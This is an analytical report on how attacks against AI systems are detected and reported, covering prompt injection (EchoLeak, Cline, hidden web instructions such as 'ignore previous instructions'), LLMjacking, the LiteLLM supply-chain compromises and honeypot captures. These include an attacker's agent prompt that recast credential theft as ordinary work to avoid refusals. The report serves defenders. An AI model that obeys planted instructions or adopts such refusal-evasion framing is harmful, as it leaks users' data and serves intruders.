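Attackers have reason to keep a method secret, because it loses its value once the maker fixes the flaw. Responsible researchers also wait before publishing. Aim and Microsoft knew about EchoLeak for about five months before the public did, so a company that relied on published reports during that time would have found nothing about it.

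A year without reports is more reassuring if an attack would probably have become public. Suppose an insurer starts with a 20% estimate that criminals attacked assistants like its own last year. If such attacks had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 2%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls to about 18%. In the second case the lack of reports changes almost nothing, as advocates of early action claim, but the insurer still needs a reason for starting at 20% and not 2%.

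### Why vulnerability disclosure fits models badly

Companies can learn about a weakness in ordinary software before anyone attacks it. A researcher tells the maker privately, the maker has an agreed time to prepare a fix, and then the details become public. EchoLeak followed this pattern because one company ran the whole service and could change it. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue that applying the existing methods to AI security in general is "doomed to fail".

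Their main reason is that flaws in a model often can't be patched cleanly. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model trained to refuse one malicious request may still accept the same request in different words. The agreed delay before publication then loses much of its purpose. Publishing the weakness informs attackers while it still works, and keeping it secret leaves customers unaware. Adversa's researcher told xAI about the Grok flaw in June 2026, but the assistant was still leaking data when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August.

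A model can also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next, which makes it hard to confirm a flaw or verify a repair. If an attack works once in every 20 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An attacker who sends it 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. Reducing the rate to one in 200 would improve the model, but there is no agreement on whether that counts as fixing the flaw.

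It may also be unclear who should receive the report. A hospital's AI assistant might use an openly available model that one company built, another adapted with medical data and a third connected to patient records. A weakness in the assistant could come from any of the three companies' work, and Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove which. Teams already tend to assume that security is someone else's job, and this uncertainty makes that assumption easier. Outsiders often cannot investigate because the model and its training data are trade secrets.

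Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) notes that the CVE programme leaves out harmful items such as backdoored models and poisoned data sets, so a company that checks only for CVE numbers will not find a warning about either. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations pool harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers can use them together when they next strengthen a model. That would help developers improve their models, but customers would still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

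### Ranking by access and consequence

A demonstration helps estimate the chance that an attempted attack would cause harm, but it gives little idea of how likely anyone is to attempt one. NIST's likelihood estimate includes both. Demonstrations are also too numerous to deal with one at a time. Bieringer and colleagues counted more than 1,500 entries in June 2025 on huntr, a site where researchers submit flaws. They want better reporting, but think it should concentrate on the weaknesses that attackers exploit, since almost every model has weaknesses that someone could demonstrate.

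Advocates of early action can reply that a company should rank its systems by what a stranger could reach through them and how much harm would follow. Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, an assistant is in danger when it can see private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. David C quotes a rule that leads to similar decisions. When a model reads something from an outsider, it should have only the permissions that the company would give that outsider.

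The insurer could apply Willison's test to three of its systems without waiting for news of an attack.

| System | Reads outsiders' text | Sees private data | Can send data out | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | First |
| Staff search tool for internal files | No | Yes | No | Later |
| Website chatbot with public information only | Yes | No | Yes | Later |

The insurer has to fill in the table carefully, because an assistant that cannot send email may still be able to leak data. EchoLeak, for example, sent data out through an image. For the email assistant, the insurer could stop the software from loading outside images and require an employee to approve every outgoing message. It could also keep customers' medical claims away from any agent that reads email from strangers. Each measure takes staff time or makes the assistant less useful, but together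 they protect against many differently worded attacks, including ones nobody has demonstrated yet.

Ranking its systems helps the insurer keep up with the number of demonstrations, because it has far fewer systems than researchers have attacks. Most new demonstrations will not change the order unless they reveal a way in or out that the insurer had overlooked. The test covers only stolen data, so it would miss an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files. The insurer also cannot use it to predict which system criminals will choose. If ten assistants all read strangers' text, see private data and can send it out, the insurer can rank some of them by likely harm, but it will need evidence of what attackers are doing to choose among the rest.

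## The case that most attacks on AI systems are ordinary intrusions

Many practitioners who look at real attacks on AI systems see familiar methods. Criminals steal keys, find servers left open to the internet, and poison software packages. Security teams have tracked these methods for years, so these practitioners think a company already gets most of the intelligence it needs. They accept that researchers can fool a model, but think attackers rarely have to.

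### Practitioners and the gradient

The argument developed before chatbots were common, when most research on attacks against AI dealt with models that classify things, such as images or web pages. Many of these attacks compute a gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. An attacker can use the gradient to alter an image just enough that the model misclassifies it. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's internal parameters or a good copy of the model.

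In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. They recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes and could then describe what happened.

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
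|---|---|
| An attack on a machine-learning model | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security incident, such as hijacked computing power or a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five attacks on models differed greatly from those in the research literature. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. In the third, job applicants flooded a recruitment system to find out what it favoured. In the fourth, workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The description of the fifth was vague.

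The survey can't establish how common such attacks are, because the participants were volunteers and only 28.7% claimed to know about attacks on machine learning, so some may have failed to notice one. Grosse and colleagues also assumed that the six data breaches had nothing to do with machine learning, but could not be sure. The survey gives clearer evidence of what worried the participants. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked for the most pressing security problems. Participants mentioned attacks on machine learning 21 times and ordinary security problems, including access control and flaws in open-source software, 35 times.

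At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess", and some of those present decided to look for evidence. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident in which an attacker had used a gradient. A security company then gave them data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages differed from anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small group of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades. They published screenshots of 100 such pages.

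This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-made gradient attack might make the detector classify a malicious page as safe with high confidence. Nobody would then have sent the page for review, so the sample would not include it.

Their economic argument doesn't depend on that sample. An attacker will normally choose the cheapest method that works, but researchers tend to measure cost by the number of queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winners needed 320 queries but submitted last. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's method, since nearly 300 extra queries may cost less than the extra working time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from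 leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

They also showed how Facebook detects spam. A spammer has to get past several layers of checks, each combining machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block mass attempts. A researcher who fools a model on its own has therefore solved only part of the attacker's problem. The presentation ended with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

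For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which the simplest gradient attacks need. About 35% let outsiders submit inputs but did not give them the model. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they studied were possible in practice, although researchers often assumed too much access. The 48.1% of participants who adapted somebody else's model could also be attacked through the supply chain, by an attacker who poisoned the original model and had no access to their systems.

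### What language models changed

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier claim about gradients for systems that detect network intrusions, noting that a real attacker cannot see the gradients of a company's deployed model. The paper does not include a new search for incidents to support the claim.

The claim that real attackers guess also supports this case less than it once did. Grosse and colleagues finished their survey in July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. An attacker can now manipulate a language model with a paragraph of plain English. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people who wrote prompts by hand did better than the automated search. Criminals still work by guessing, but a guess can now be enough to take over an email assistant, and no older kind of intrusion works that way.

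Access to language models is also a new target for ordinary thieves, with resale value because large models are expensive to run. Companies have started keeping the access keys for many paid models in one place.

### LLMjacking

In LLMjacking, the thief may use a key that a developer published by accident, a key stolen from a hacked computer, or a model server that accepts requests from anyone. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* also lists hastily built test systems and gateways (programs that pass requests on to a company's paid accounts). Most of these accept requests in the same format, so a thief can search for them with one scanner.

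The thief then checks which models the key gives access to, and either uses them or sells access. He can sell access through a proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests using the stolen key. Customers never see the key, and he can switch to another stolen key when the owner cancels it. The owner pays the provider for every request, or pays for the computing power if the model runs on the owner's machines. The provider sees only the owner's account, so the thief also avoids being banned.

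The cloud security company Sysdig gave LLMjacking its name in May 2024. In the case it described, intruders exploited a flaw known since 2021 in Laravel, a common tool for building websites, and took cloud credentials from the server. Their script could test stolen credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig estimated that, in the worst case, heavy use of an expensive model could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

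In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over the sale of such access. In February 2025, it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the network collected customers' keys from public sources, used them to enter AI accounts, altered what the services would do and resold access. Some members built the tools and others supplied them to buyers, who produced harmful images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities. The network needed some knowledge of AI to get around the services' safety limits, but not to enter the accounts with exposed keys.

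A company can defend itself with measures it should already have. It can search its published code for access keys, cancel any it finds, limit what each account may spend and require a login on every model server. The same measures apply even if thieves use the model in a new way. Symantec's decoy server, for example, caught a tool that makes stolen models plan further break-ins.

### The LiteLLM compromise

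The best evidence for the ordinary-intrusion argument is the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. SecurityWeek cites an estimate that 36% of cloud environments contain it.

The attackers attacked other targets before LiteLLM. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign by a criminal group called TeamPCP through five sets of targets in nine days.

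| March 2026 | Target | What developers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy | Scanning software for security problems |
| 20–22 | Dozens of npm packages | Building JavaScript programs |
| 23 | Checkmarx tools | Testing code for security problems |
| 24 | LiteLLM | Connecting programs to language models |
| 27 | Telnyx | Adding phone services to programs |

At each stage the attackers reused access or methods from the one before. They used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, which collected more credentials from the machines that ran it. LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy before each release, and its *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attackers got in that way. They uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process.

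Both versions contained a program that searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers. It then installed a second program that kept checking for further instructions from the attackers. Where it could, the malware also spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program used the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 was worse because the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM.

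Developers noticed the attack partly by luck. According to Trend Micro, a mistake in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until a computer crashed. Without that mistake, the theft might have gone on much longer.

LiteLLM said the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to removal, and more than 119,000 downloads. A company that searched only those 40 minutes of its records could have missed an infection. The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Companies that had already fixed the version number, called pinning, did not receive the malware unless they chose to upgrade. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package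 of the software with its dependencies, was safe because it also used pinning.

Nearly 2,500 companies were hit, according to Gerke's *TeamPCP*. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was the first to admit it was affected, according to SANS (2026). It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, recorded interviews and passports. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* says that Mercor has not confirmed the amount or whether the data is genuine. It also cites a Wired report that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

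Hardly any of this was specific to machine learning. The attackers did not query, copy or mislead a model, and they used similar methods against a phone-service package three days later. Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the group put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools. Victims also received the usual advice to remove the bad version, replace every key the computer could reach and look for anything the attackers had left behind. PyPI recommends that developers pin versions and wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes.

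Warnings also went out through existing channels. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, has an entry for the two LiteLLM versions. NHS England (2026) and the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) had both issued alerts by 25 March, the day after the attack. Defenders of the existing system, such as the IT-ISAC, which objects to a new centre for AI threats, could cite this record. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) nevertheless classes the case as an AI incident, because it involved AI systems and their development. A rising count of AI incidents may therefore include many that ordinary security teams already know how to handle.

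The attackers' interest in AI was more obvious when LiteLLM was compromised a second time, in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the company accidentally published a file containing a master key in May, then removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. An attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents, and from there took control of LiteLLM's code repositories. On 21 October the attacker released an infected version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying Amazon cloud credentials stolen through this supply-chain attack to see which AI models they could reach, which looks like LLMjacking.

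The second attack also got past some protections that had worked or that experts had recommended in the spring. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, says that the infected version reached both PyPI and the company's container registries, from which customers download Docker images. PyPI had advised developers to require a person's approval before each release, but Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to both submit and approve the malicious packages.

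### Attacks that ordinary tools do not recognise

The argument is weakest for attacks in which the harmful part is ordinary text. Most security software looks for known malicious files and addresses, and for unusual behaviour. An email with instructions for the insurer's assistant to forward ten invoices contains no malware, and the assistant sends the invoices from its own account, as it might in normal use.

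Krawczyk and colleagues argue that conventional threat intelligence was not designed for the risks to AI systems. They cite an analysis of 500 attacks, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% its data and only 11.2% the way it was deployed. The analysis drew on a data set of model vulnerabilities linked to ATLAS, which has only 68 case studies, many of them researchers' tests. The percentages probably describe what researchers study better than what criminals do, so they don't refute the argument that most attacks are ordinary intrusions, as they would if all 500 were incidents with victims.

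Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) calls AI systems "primary targets" and points out that prompt injection does not depend on a traditional software flaw, but an intrusion using stolen credentials doesn't need one either. Cyble sells threat intelligence, so it gains if customers think they need more of it.

Real attacks with victims are better evidence, and one of the clearest involved Cline, an AI programming assistant. Cline used a language model to sort bug reports on GitHub. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to put instructions in a report's title, make the model run commands and eventually steal the keys Cline used to publish its software. Cline fixed the flaw but failed to cancel one of the keys. On 17 February somebody used that key to release an altered version of Cline, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. Users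 downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. Khan said that another person had found his test and used the method to steal the key.

The attack on Cline began with prompt injection, which the company could not have learned about from a list of malicious files. Cline needed AI-specific knowledge to deal with that step, but the rest of the attack was like the one on LiteLLM in October, with an uncancelled key and a bad release. Cline's users, on thousands of computers, faced an ordinary supply-chain attack. They needed almost no knowledge of AI to respond, only an ordinary alert naming the bad version.

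Malicious add-ons for agents also combine ordinary and AI-specific methods. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email, had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Its developer had first published 15 harmless versions. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, but none came forward as a victim. A reviewer who compared the new version with the previous one could have spotted the added line without knowing anything about language models. The written instructions in the OpenClaw skills that spread Atomic could lead an agent to the malware, but Atomic itself was a known program that ordinary security tools could look for.

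These cases are stronger evidence against the claim that defenders need no AI-specific intelligence than against the claim that most known attacks are ordinary. In each case, the damage came from a stolen key or a malicious program, and an existing defence could have limited it. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw with no known victim, shows that an attack can work without a stolen key or a malicious program. A criminal who used the same method would have left very little for a conventional security team to search for.

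Ordinary intrusions may also be overrepresented among the known cases because they are often easier to notice. A stolen key produces a bill, and the LiteLLM malware crashed a computer, but an assistant can leak a file without any such sign. The evidence supports the claim that most reported attacks on AI systems are ordinary intrusions, but it can't show that the unreported ones are too.

The insurer could respond to an alert about LiteLLM with its existing staff and tools, by checking which versions it runs and replacing its keys. For the email assistant, the insurer would also need someone who knows what the assistant reads and what it can do afterwards, because an alert is unlikely to include details of the next message that will mislead it.

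## How much of what happens is reported

An attack on an AI system becomes public only after someone notices it, realises that it involved an AI system and tells someone outside the organisation. A researcher, journalist or database editor then has to write it up. Each step leaves out some attacks.

An organisation whose model access is stolen may be unable to report what the thieves used it for, because it has no record. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how the security firm Permiso investigated such thefts at several organisations, where thieves had used Amazon cloud accounts to run language models. None of the organisations had switched on full logging, and Amazon's standard logs leave out prompts and answers, so the victims could not see what the thieves had done with the models. Permiso therefore published its own test key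 on GitHub, with logging on. Somebody picked it up within minutes, and over two days the models answered more than 75,000 requests, almost all of them for sexual role play. The original victims could have reported the theft, but they had no record of the business it supplied.

Public sources on attacks differ in how many of these steps they depend on. An incident database needs all of them, while a decoy system needs far fewer because the researcher owns and monitors the supposed victim.

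### Incident and vulnerability databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database with help from volunteers. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. Most of the incidents are not attacks. Typical entries include a trading algorithm that caused a sudden market crash and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest.

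Attacks are hard to pick out from the other entries in the database. It has optional labels for details such as an attacker's intent, but volunteers often leave them blank. Visible harms are also more likely to be included. A man wrongly arrested by the police knows about it and may talk to a reporter, while a company whose assistant leaked a file may not know it happened. Some entries are security findings with no known attacker. One AI Incident Database report describes a researcher who collected 143,000 chatbot conversations that anyone could read online and found cloud access keys among them. This finding is an exposure rather than an attack, although someone may have used the keys.

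The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses that contributors submit. In March 2026, its public pages showed 40 vulnerabilities, none from after 2023, and ten reports of particular cases, two of them from 2025. One of those two describes a real fault but no attack: a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. AVID's size depends mostly on its contributors, and Krawczyk and colleagues think it needs more of them. The huntr site already had far more entries in 2025, so AVID's count of 40 cannot measure how many weaknesses people have found.

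CVE numbers are far more plentiful, but how many a product has depends on how closely researchers examine it. The security firm Intruder calculated that OpenClaw, under its earlier name ClawdBot, averaged 1.5 new CVE numbers a day. An obscure agent with the same faults might have none because nobody has looked for them. Neither count measures how often criminals attacked the product.

A newer list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, comes closer to counting attacks, but it covers those in which the attacker used AI or probably did. It had 289 cases as of 17 November 2026, and only some of them, such as Storm-2139's resale of stolen access to Microsoft's models, are also attacks on AI systems.

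The ledger's maintainers grade 146 cases "confirmed", 110 "strong" and 33 "suspected". A "confirmed" grade requires evidence, but that evidence can come from a single interested party, such as a model provider that cites its own records. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the maintainers know the remaining 31 only through an incident database. A case with one publisher may be accurate, but if that publisher made a mistake, nobody else has corrected it. The maintainers warn that they are counting published reports, which reflect what people noticed and wrote up.

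### What AI companies publish

Companies that sell access to models also publish reports on selected attackers and campaigns they catch on their own services. Google, for example, reports on attackers who use AI as a tool and disables the accounts of people who abuse its model Gemini. Readers cannot calculate a rate of attack from such reports, because they don't know how many cases the company left out or missed.

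Some security specialists learn from AI vendors' threat reports, while others dismiss them as marketing, according to Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. This split was visible when Anthropic reported a largely automated attack carried out with its model Claude.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, mostly defends the AI companies that publish reports of attacks. For years, security specialists complained that firms hid their breaches, and many security vendors still disclose breaches only when they have to. AI companies have begun to publish voluntarily, and only they can see what an attacker typed into their models. A security team that ignores the reports may miss an attack method it could have prepared for. Each report also puts pressure on other providers to publish.

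Sceptics have reason to doubt providers' reports of attacks, because providers benefit from publishing them, and Forrester concedes much of this. Lack of trust keeps many businesses from buying AI, so a provider gains when it can show that it detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Publishing also lets a provider show politicians that it can regulate itself. Outsiders usually have no access to the records they would need to check a provider's account.

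The commercial motive gives more reason to doubt that the published cases are representative than to doubt that they happened. A provider has good reason to publish an attack that it stopped, has less reason to publish one that it noticed late, and cannot publish one that it never noticed. The reports are therefore useful evidence that attackers can and do use a method, but poor evidence of how often they succeed. Details that outsiders can check, such as the attacker's network addresses or a sample of the malicious files, make an individual report easier to trust, but they do not make the published cases more representative.

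### Security firms' records

Security firms publish figures from telemetry, the records their products send back from customers' computers. Telemetry can reveal attacks that the customer never noticed or would never have announced. But it covers only organisations that bought the product, and only behaviour that the product recognises or an analyst thinks to look for.

Red Canary called prompt injection a dominant way of attacking AI infrastructure in 2025. That places it high among the threats the firm described, but a company cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from a ranking without knowing how many organisations were monitored and how many of them were attacked.

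Large numbers in security firms' reports may also count possible targets rather than actual attacks. Sysdig cites about 175,000 servers in more than 130 countries that anyone on the internet can reach and that run Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. The same account describes one observed case of misuse, in which an attacker used exposed model capacity to power an automated hacking tool on 12 June 2026.

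### What decoys record

A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers set up to record how attackers behave. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* argues that decoys fill a gap left by customers' records and laboratory work. The company's network of decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on AI infrastructure. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and builds its products' detection rules from these findings, but its argument holds for anyone's decoys, because they record attacks without a victim having to notice anything or agree to publish.

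In the summer of 2026, Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an AI service with no password. Help Net Security reports that it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

The decoy's most useful capture came from an attacker who believed he had found a free model and sent it the entire prompt for his hacking agent, including descriptions of about 74 tools. The prompt told the model to scan for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking permission. To prevent refusals, it described reading other people's passwords and keys as ordinary programming work and cast the model as a fictional companion who would betray the operator by saying no. The next day, a request from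 another address contained a disguised script for installing mining software, apparently written for servers that handle camera video. The decoy saved both requests without running them. A real victim that didn't log prompts would have had a high computing bill but no copy of the instructions.

The 127,000 requests were not necessarily all attacks. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) repeatedly found the title question in the logs of a decoy for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Somebody was sending the question to many servers to find out which had a working model behind them. Stevens interpreted this as a search for models to use, not necessarily to break into.

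Much of the traffic has nothing to do with AI. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy server that the search service Shodan found within three hours of its launch. Requests testing what the server could do began an hour later. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23%, about 26,000, were aimed at AI. The rest presumably came from the scanning that any server on the internet attracts.

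Other researchers count sessions, which may each contain many requests. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports more than 91,000 attack sessions on an Ollama decoy between October 2025 and January 2026. The sessions revealed two campaigns, one that tried to make servers connect to outside addresses and one that compiled a list of exposed models. Techzine reports 35,000 sessions on decoys run by Pillar Security from December 2025 to January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Pillar traced them to an organised trade in which attackers find exposed AI systems, check that they work and make money from the access. Adding these figures together or treating the largest as the worst attack would be a mistake, because the decoys ran for different periods and posed as different systems, and the researchers counted activity in different units.

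A few attackers can also produce many events. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, September 2026) describes the theft of 53 fake Amazon keys from a group of decoys over six days. Six rented machines posing as a web crawler called GrokBot carried out all the thefts. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to use the key on the cheapest model in Amazon's Bedrock service. A table of incidents could fairly list this as 53 stolen keys, six hostile addresses or one campaign.

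Decoys mostly record attackers who try everything they can reach. An empty server has no customers, reputation or interesting email, so it will rarely attract someone who has studied a particular insurer and written a message for its AI assistant. Automated searches for keys and open servers therefore probably make up a smaller share of all attacks than of the attacks decoys record.

They have nevertheless caught some prompt injection. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who sent instructions to several tools for building AI agents, hoping that an agent would run a command on its computer. The attackers couldn't see the agent's answer, so they used a method from attacks on websites, in which the attacker learns of success through a separate channel, for example when the victim's computer contacts an address the attacker controls. Wiz calls this "blind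 prompt injection". It is direct evidence that people outside laboratories attempt prompt injection at scale. Voluntary reports show such attempts only in scattered cases such as Cline.

### Two million marked prompts

The security firm Dragos also used bait, but to look for thefts from companies that run AI models for others. From July to November 2026, a team led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The secrets included web links and working keys to test accounts at Amazon. No legitimate system had reason to use them.

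Moore put each secret in only one request and sent it to only one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If somebody later used a secret, Moore knew which request had leaked. To test the intermediaries that resell access, he sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and checked which secrets were later used. Some stolen secrets came from requests that a provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concluded that the thief was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems.

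The team found signs of break-ins at three or more companies that host models for customers. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on paid models and created new accounts to keep their access. Customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, so the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

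Hardly any of this would have appeared in a public source without the test. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July. Dragos published its findings on 19 November, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* says the three providers didn't know about the breaches until Dragos told them. If so, even a law requiring every company to report known attacks would have produced no reports from these three.

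Public reporting remained incomplete afterwards. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them, but neither it nor Dragos named them. Three hosting companies, Phala, Together AI and Novita, posted disclosures, but no published source links these companies to the removals. Customers who had used a small provider since July could not be sure whether the breaches had affected their data.

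Other findings in the study are privacy failures rather than attacks. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links from more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of the requests he had marked as not to be collected or kept. Somebody in China opened one link 24 days after Moore sent it. Some American hosting companies were reselling the laboratory's models, so a prompt sent to an American company could reach China. A count of "leaks" that included these cases would mix attacks with careless or undisclosed handling of data.

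The study proves that unreported breaches existed, but it cannot establish how common they are. Although it used two million prompts, the sample size that matters here is the number of providers, because even thousands of prompts to one provider reveal at most whether that provider leaks. Three breached companies out of 20 would suggest that breaches are far more common than three out of 200 would. The test also misses any thief who copies prompts without touching the bait, so three is a minimum for the providers that Moore tested.

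### Prompt injections on public web pages

Researchers can search public web pages for hidden instructions without waiting for anyone to fall victim. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers also added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

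The search produced 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and checked them, one by one where necessary. They confirmed 15,387 instructions meant for AI systems, on 11,722 pages. The Common Crawl part contained 9,676 of these pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched.

The reviewers then judged what each instruction was for. An instruction could have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

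| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Example of what the AI system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a long series of random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Refrain from training on the page |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in a form |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | Drop its instructions and do something else |
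| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal its hidden instructions or secrets |

Only 13 instructions tried to steal data, and nine of those asked for the system's own hidden instructions. Site owners wrote many of the others to defend against programs that copy their pages. Attacks and defences can be hard to tell apart. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who tells a crawler to return random numbers may only want to keep it off the site.

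The total also depends on whether one counts pages, sites or templates. One instruction, to tell a story about a given subject, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two sites, so one site owner's decision can add hundreds of cases to the total. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of everything the researchers found.

Much of the headline number reflects older instructions that nobody had counted before, rather than a new wave of attacks in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

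The researchers tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. These rates are far below those that Nasr and colleagues achieved against defended models, mainly because nobody had tailored these instructions to the model or the task. Some trials also failed because the page was too long for the model to read. An agent with tools might behave differently from a model that only writes summaries.

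Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It looked for common phrases, used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and then had people check the results. It also found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and efforts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to delete every file on the computer, but Google thought these unlikely to succeed.

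Google repeated the search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Because Google used the same method each time, this is better evidence of a real increase than a growing list of news reports. But Google gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The editions also vary in size between two and three billion pages, and Google did not say whether it had adjusted for that.

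Both searches probably missed many attacks. They covered public pages and known phrases, mostly in English, and left out most social media. A site can also show a hidden instruction only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Most importantly, neither search covered email. The results weaken the idea that competent data thieves were already common on the web in early 2026, but they give an insurer almost no information about the email it receives.

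### Why more reports need not mean more attacks

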